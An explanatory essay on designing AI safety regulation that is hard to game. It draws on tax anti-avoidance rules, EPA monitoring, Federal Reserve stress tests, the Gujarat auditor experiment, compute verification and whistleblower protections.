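Tax authorities combine precise rules with a broad standard. The tax code sets exactly what each person owes, and a general anti-avoidance rule lets officials ignore an arrangement that follows the wording but has no real purpose except to reduce tax. Since 2010, American law has required certain transactions to meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the effect on federal income tax, and has required the taxpayer to have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. In Britain, a 2013 law covers arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and officials must consult an independent panel before applying the law.

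An AI law could include a similar clause. The regulator could treat a developer as covered by a duty if the developer arranged its training mainly to escape that duty and the resulting model still posed the danger the duty addresses. Without the second condition, the clause would penalise a developer that avoided the rule by building a weaker and safer model.

Such a clause could work even if officials seldom used it. In the example above, the large developer gains only $0.9 million by shrinking its run, because it saves $5 million in compliance costs but loses $4.1 million. If there is a 20% chance that the regulator will make it comply anyway, its expected saving falls to $4 million, and shrinking the run no longer pays.

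The clause would create uncertainty for honest developers. A company that adopts a more efficient training method for purely commercial reasons may fall below the threshold, and it would have to keep evidence of its motives in case an official asked. Companies that did intend to avoid the rule would learn not to write this down. Tax authorities reduce the uncertainty by ruling on some transactions in advance, and they can draw on decades of court decisions. An AI regulator would have no such decisions at first, so it would be fairer to use the clause only to impose the duties a company had escaped, without a fine.

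A narrower clause leaves companies in less doubt about what to avoid. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for example, forbids large platforms from splitting up their services to stay below its thresholds, but other tactics remain open.

### Where in the supply chain should a standard fall?

Many AI products pass through at least two companies. A general developer trains a model, and a specialist adapts it for a use such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how a safety standard affects both companies. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue. The general developer brings the product to safety level x, and the specialist raises it to y. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

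In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, and each company's costs rise with the square of what it contributes:

general developer's profit = s × y − x²

specialist's profit = (1 − s) × y − (y − x)²

Here s is the general developer's share of the revenue. If s is one half and there is no regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the safety level, for a final level of 0.50, and each earns about 0.19.

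Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, slightly less than the 0.50 the two companies achieved without a rule. The general developer no longer has to contribute to safety, because the specialist must reach 0.49 or leave the market. The specialist still makes a tiny profit by complying, so it stays. Safety falls to 0.49, while the general developer's profit rises to about 0.25.

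With the revenue split held at a half, a weaker standard can do more damage. A minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety to 0.38. Below 0.375, the general developer would lose more revenue from the less safe product than it saved, so it would keep contributing as before. The range of harmful standards is wider when the general developer takes more of the revenue:

| General developer's share | Minimum levels that reduce safety |
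|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.375 to 0.50 |
| 80% | About 0.30 to 0.50 |

Laufer and colleagues proved that in this version some weak standard will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. A standard at or above the unregulated level can't backfire. They also found that setting standards for both companies can make everyone better off. For example, if the general developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Each company benefits when the other does more, but without a rule neither can rely on the other to do so.

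These results are theoretical, and they depend on customers paying for safety. A hospital may pay more for a reliable model, but few customers will pay extra for one that refuses to help terrorists. If customers paid nothing for safety, neither company in this version would supply any, so a minimum could not reduce it.

The American state laws avoid this problem. CSIS notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on model developers, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 also covered auditors and companies that supply computing power. The result is a reason for caution about regulating only particular uses and leaving the developers of general models alone.

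### Liability and common law

Some legal scholars would avoid almost all new rules for AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the existing law of torts (civil wrongs), contracts and crimes can deal with new technologies, as it has before. On this view, legislators can't learn enough detail to write good rules for a fast-moving field. Large companies influence the rules that legislators do write, and agencies then find those rules slow and legally risky to update. Courts can instead apply general principles to each new case.

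Dickinson's objections to specific rules also suggest an advantage of liability. If a developer must pay for the harm it causes, it gains nothing by improving a proxy. It can use everything it knows, including things no regulator knows, to find the cheapest way to prevent harm. It can also change its precautions as the technology changes, without an amendment to the law.

The main objections are that a company may be unable to pay and that some harms can't be undone. Steven Shavell, an economist who studies law, explained the first in the 1980s. Suppose a $30 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. That reduces the expected harm by $50 million, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm would buy the safeguard. But a developer with only $2 billion can't lose more than that. The safeguard reduces its expected loss by only $10 million, so the developer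 won't spend $30 million on it.

Developers can also game liability rules. A company could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, much as the banks moved loans into conduits. Lawmakers could respond by requiring insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect safeguards. But no insurer could cover a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and payment would not undo the deaths. The California report also says powerful AI could cause irreversible harms.

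Courts may struggle with smaller cases too. A victim may be unable to prove that an attack depended on a model's advice, or may not know that a model was involved. Liability is therefore a weak way to prevent a first catastrophe, and is most useful for harms that are fairly common, traceable and small enough for a company to pay for, such as a chatbot's false accusation against a named person.

Liability and advance rules can work together. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports on the CLAIM Act, a bill by Representative Lori Trahan that would help third parties sue developers. The SAFE AI Act, another federal proposal, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could cover incidents like the Hugging Face breach.

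### The current proposals

The California agency report of November 2026 and three federal bills use different triggers and checks. The federal entries in the table follow *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), except for the FRONTIER Act's tiers. Those follow Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), which describes the original version of the bill.

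| Proposal | Trigger | Who checks | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California agency report | Being an AI company | Independent verifiers | Set baseline standards; order an emergency shutdown; cap AI systems that design their successors |
| FRONTIER Act | Developing frontier AI, with duties that depend on the developer's size | Independent verifiers | Block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
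| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model | Independent verifiers | Refuse approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act | Using a frontier model internally or releasing it | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards; block a release; order an emergency halt; limit growth in capability |

The Governor of California describes the state agency's baseline standards as applying to every AI company, so there would be no threshold for companies to stay just below. But the standards would burden thousands of harmless firms unless the state made the duties light for most of them. California has already passed laws to set up a framework for independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors.

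The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in December, would create a licensing system. If approval is necessary only for release, developers will have another reason to keep their strongest models in-house. The SAFE AI Act would close that gap by having government evaluators test models before internal use as well. It would also let the commerce secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. Because that standard is broad, developers would find it harder to design around than a numerical threshold, but also harder to predict.

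None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Developers therefore could not use the federal law to escape stricter duties in California or Illinois.

The SAFE AI Act would also let a federal agency make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities, or the resources used to develop them, can grow. A limit on growth gives a developer a reason to exaggerate its starting point and then make later scores look low. If a capability score could rise by at most 10 points a year, a developer whose model really scored 150 but was recorded at 155 could reach 165 the next year instead of 160. Government evaluators could reduce this problem by running the same tests both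 times. But according to Hashim and colleagues, most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so developers would have time to prepare for the first measurement.

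## How can tests and audits be made hard to game?

A firm that knows when officials will take a measurement can prepare for it. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate pollution (fine dust and soot) and uses monitoring stations to check whether each county meets the limits. To save money, it lets many stations take readings only once every six days, and it publishes the schedule in advance.

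Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around stations that took readings one day in six. Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent readings had been close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been clean. There was no gap around stations that took readings every day, and the gap disappeared when a station closed.

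The EPA penalises whole counties, so local governments have a reason to help. On days when the stations were running, cities were 10% more likely to issue warnings asking people to pollute less. The gaps also tended to be large in places with many wood-product factories, which often run below full capacity and so can easily cut production for a day.

A gap of 1.6% can change a result. One of the limits was a three-year average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If ground readings changed by the same percentage as the satellite readings, a county with a true average of 15.1 would have recorded 14.9 and passed.

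Daily readings at all of these stations would have cost about $12 million a year, on top of the $48 million already spent on the network. A random schedule would have needed no extra readings, but staff collect the filters by hand, and the EPA wanted to avoid the cost of organising collection on random days. Neither daily nor random readings would help if a station's operator can switch it off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with signs of strategic shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

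### When does it help to announce a test?

Surprise checks sometimes deter less than announced ones. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) explains why with the example of police and speeding drivers. If a few officers patrol a long road and nobody knows where they are, the risk of a fine may be so low that everyone speeds everywhere. Announcing the officers' location at least slows traffic there. With more officers or larger fines, keeping the location secret works better, because drivers then slow down along the whole road.

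The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards. Suppose a law requires a developer to have safeguards against ten dangers, and each safeguard costs $4 million. The regulator can check only two safeguards a year and fines the developer for each one it finds missing.

| Fine | Expected fine per missing safeguard if the choice is secret | Safeguards built if secret | Safeguards built if announced |
|---|---|---|---|
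| $3m | $0.6m | 0 | 0 |
| $10m | $2m | 0 | 2 |
| $30m | $6m | 10 | 2 |

Secrecy works only if the fine multiplied by the chance of a check exceeds the cost of the safeguard. The fine has to exceed $20 million with two checks, or $8 million with five. California's maximum of $1 million is too low in either case, so under SB 53 a developer would need some other reason to build the safeguards, such as fear of bad publicity. Weak penalties may also partly explain why random audits added so little in Xufeng He's simulated market.

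A regulator can also combine the two approaches. With three checks and a fine of $30 million, it could announce that it will always check the safeguard against biological weapons and choose two of the other nine at random. Each of those nine has a 22% chance of being checked, so the developer faces an expected fine of $6.7 million for skipping one, and it builds all ten.

### Should banks know how their stress test works?

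American regulators have argued over a similar choice. Each year the Federal Reserve simulates how large banks would fare in a severe recession. Since 2020 the result has helped determine how much capital each bank must hold. If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 8.5% in the simulation and it plans to pay out 0.5% in dividends, it must hold a 4% buffer above the basic minimum. A bank that improves its result can therefore operate with less capital.

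For years the Federal Reserve published its stress test scenarios and a general description of its models, but not the full equations. Banking associations sued in December 2024, demanding more openness. In October 2025 the board released the models' equations, variables and coefficients in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). It also proposed to invite comments every year on its scenarios and on important changes to the models.

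Michael Barr, a board member who voted against the proposal, predicted in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimate. Suppose a bank expects to lose 8% on one kind of loan in a recession, but the published model predicts 5%. If the bank moves $10 billion into these loans from loans on which it and the model both predict a 5% loss, its test result stays the same while its expected loss in a recession rises by $300 million.

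Barr also expected the comments to weaken the test over time. Banks have good reason to point out where a model overstates their losses, but no reason to point out where it understates them. If the Federal Reserve corrects only the errors it hears about, capital requirements will fall even if every correction is justified. Updating the models will also take longer. Barr compared this with how supervisors' tests of the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac became formulaic and missed the growing risks before the 2008 crisis.

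Some banks have gamed stress tests. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, a speech from September 2025, Barr describes how, in the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term protection against a deep recession. It was cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and it reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But the banks would have had to keep renewing it, and that would have become far too expensive once a real recession began. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. The banks had not seen the full models, but they knew roughly what kind of recession the test would simulate, so keeping the equations secret only partly prevented gaming.

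The other side argued that more openness would make the test fairer and more accurate. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve Board's vice chair for supervision, criticised the test's "limited transparency", its large changes from year to year and the lack of a meaningful way to appeal. Two other board members, Waller (2025) and Miran (2025), said that outside comment would improve the models. The Federal Reserve added that banks could plan their capital better and that investors could judge a bank's risks more easily. Academics and analysts might also report errors that banks would rather not mention, which would partly answer Barr's concern about one-sided comments.

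In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. On 30 September it sided with the supporters and adopted the final rules, with Barr again the only member opposed. The averaging of results over two years will begin in 2028, according to 鲍's Chinese news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Federal Reserve expects its changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will also face two simulated market shocks each year, and only the worse result will count, which makes it less useful to prepare for just one.

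It is too early to know whether gaming will increase. Barr objects that nobody can take back a published model. This is a strong reason for caution, because publishing too much is harder to correct than keeping too much secret.

Barr would have preferred to separate the test from capital requirements and raise the fixed requirements to compensate. Banks would then gain less from a good result, and supervisors could change the scenarios freely, though the requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely. AI regulators could similarly run some tests only to learn about a model, without attaching duties to the score. For tests with consequences, they could publish the dangers covered and the standard a model must meet but keep the questions secret.

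### The Gujarat experiment

Even a well-designed test does little good if the person running it wants to please the company. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting factories in 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to be technically qualified, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

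These safeguards did not work. Factories paid about $500 on average for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about $850. Some auditors were apparently skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative in 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories in a new scheme, which differed from the old one in four ways:

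- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $950, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received about $750 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,100.

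Under the old scheme, auditors had reported what the regulator wanted to see. According to the team's policy report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), auditors put 73% of their readings for particles in factory smoke between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. When the engineers measured a sample of the same factories, only 19% were in that range, and the readings were generally much higher.

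Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old scheme falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new scheme reduced these false readings by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both schemes at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new scheme (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories under the old scheme account for part of it. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

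The dirtiest factories improved most, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. In practice, the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories risked the most from an honest report.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed, but there is some weaker evidence. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations under the new scheme at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. Under the old scheme, auditors also seemed to become more accurate after the engineers had checked their work. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the results, because audit firms that worked under both schemes had the extra income in both.

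The changes probably also depend on one another. If a factory can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when someone checks the readings. If the regulator assigns auditors but the fee doesn't cover the work, the auditors will skip measurements. If the fee is generous but nobody checks the readings, auditors can still take bribes.

More frequent inspections achieved less. In a parallel trial, the regulator doubled its own inspections of some factories from two to four a year. Inspectors cited these factories for more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues thought this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

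### Who should evaluate AI developers?

The new American rules for AI audits mostly keep the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, where companies hired their own auditors. Illinois bars fees that depend on an auditor's findings, but developers there will still choose their auditors, who may hope to be hired again. Picking among evaluators gives a developer much the same advantage as testing many variants and publishing the best score.

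California has passed two laws on AI auditors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which the state approves "independent verification organizations". If someone sues a developer over harm, the court can consider the developer's audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The state must publish its approval criteria by 1 May 2027. From 2029, AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence.

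Neither law requires a frontier developer to have an audit. SB 813 gives developers a reason to want one, because it would help them in court, but a lenient approved verifier would help them as much as a strict one unless the court looked closely at the verifier's work. The law's effect will therefore depend on whether California checks the verifiers' work after approving them. California has gone further for chatbots that act as companions to children. Their operators will need independent child safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

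The federal government is relying on voluntary audits. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements voluntary commitments that companies made to President Trump in a White House accord in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before it is clear which standards the auditors should apply.

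Under a scheme like Gujarat's, the regulator would assign the evaluators and pay them from a fee charged to all large developers. Repeat checks might work better for AI than for pollution, because a second evaluator can test exactly the same version of a model, while a factory's emissions can change between visits. A large difference between two evaluators' results would therefore be harder to explain away.

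Other parts of the scheme would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier model. An evaluator assigned to one developer may therefore still hope for other work from it. Paying for accuracy is also difficult when the result is a judgement. Two evaluators should get similar scores on the same test, but they may honestly disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If their pay depended on agreeing, they would have a reason to guess each other's opinion.

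An independent evaluator also needs enough access to find problems. Since refusals can hide what a model is able to do, the evaluator needs a version that doesn't refuse, and probably records of how the developer trained it. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record secret test questions and train later models on them. The evaluator must then write new questions for each test, get the developer to run the model without keeping records, or take a copy of the model, which gives thieves another place to steal it from.

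Evaluators can also open ordinary customer accounts and test models already on sale without notice, much as engineers found Volkswagen's cheating by driving its cars on the road. This would reveal whether a developer had given the official evaluator a safer version than its customers receive. It wouldn't work for models a developer uses only internally.

Finally, somebody with the power to act has to see the results, because an honest report may change nothing if only the developer sees it. But publishing everything would reveal test questions and possibly dangerous information. A reasonable compromise is to send the full report directly to the regulator and publish a summary written by the evaluator. The developer could point out errors and ask for specific secrets to be removed, but it couldn't block publication, a power Anthropic had over one of METR's reviews.

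### Checking how companies use their computers

Compute thresholds need checking too. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU's rules and the revoked US executive order both relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. The most practical check available now is cloud companies' billing records, which already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. But these records don't cover a developer's own data centres, and a customer can split its work among several providers.

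Software can also detect AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It was right 95% of the time in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against a company trying to disguise its work. Chips that securely count their own operations would be harder to game. Ansari cites an estimate that these chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

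*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a way to verify a slowdown in AI development by checking what companies use their compute for, as well as how much they use. Each company would record all its computing work and separate research that makes models more capable from other uses, such as serving customers. It would publish the share of compute going to each, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the figures. In one example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one.

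Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to get around it. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This is their own estimate, and nobody has tried the system on an uncooperative company. If the 6% is a share of all compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities might be using 26%, almost a third more than it admitted.

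It is particularly hard to decide what counts as capabilities research, since some work makes models both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen would count such work as capabilities research. They also suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company has put in the other category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If 10% of that category's compute went to capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If 2% did, the chance would be 45%. The sample helps only if readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

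Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal liability. They suggest that companies first include the figures in their SB 53 frameworks and later move them into financial disclosures, or that governments require the reports by law. A chief executive who is liable for a figure has a reason to check it internally before signing. Liability is less effective at stopping companies from exploiting a generous definition, because they can shift work into a favourable category without stating anything they know to be false.

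### Employees who report problems

Employees can reveal what a company never shows its auditor. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees brought 17% of the cases to light, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the cases.

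The more people a scheme involves, the harder it is to keep secret. If 50 employees know that a company is misreporting its compute, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With five employees, it is 10%. Detailed records can therefore help even if auditors never read most of them, because falsifying them takes more people. This advantage will shrink if AI agents take over more of the work and fewer people see it.

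SB 53's whistleblower protection covers a narrowly defined group of employees. That definition may leave out engineers who schedule training runs and accountants who classify spending, who may be the people most likely to notice false compute figures or a model specially prepared for a test. Moses considers the protection good enough to leave alone for now, but extending it to all employees and contractors would cost the state very little.

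Offering a reward would be harder under current law. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. The same share of SB 53's maximum fine would be at most $300,000 per violation, which may not make up for a lost career at an AI company. A legislature could set a fixed reward instead.

Companies can also adapt to whistleblowers, for example by limiting what each employee knows. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity, and it released most former employees from the agreements. A regulator that relies on employees therefore needs to make sure such contracts can't stop them from speaking to it. It also needs to check what they report, since an employee may be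 mistaken or see only part of what happened.
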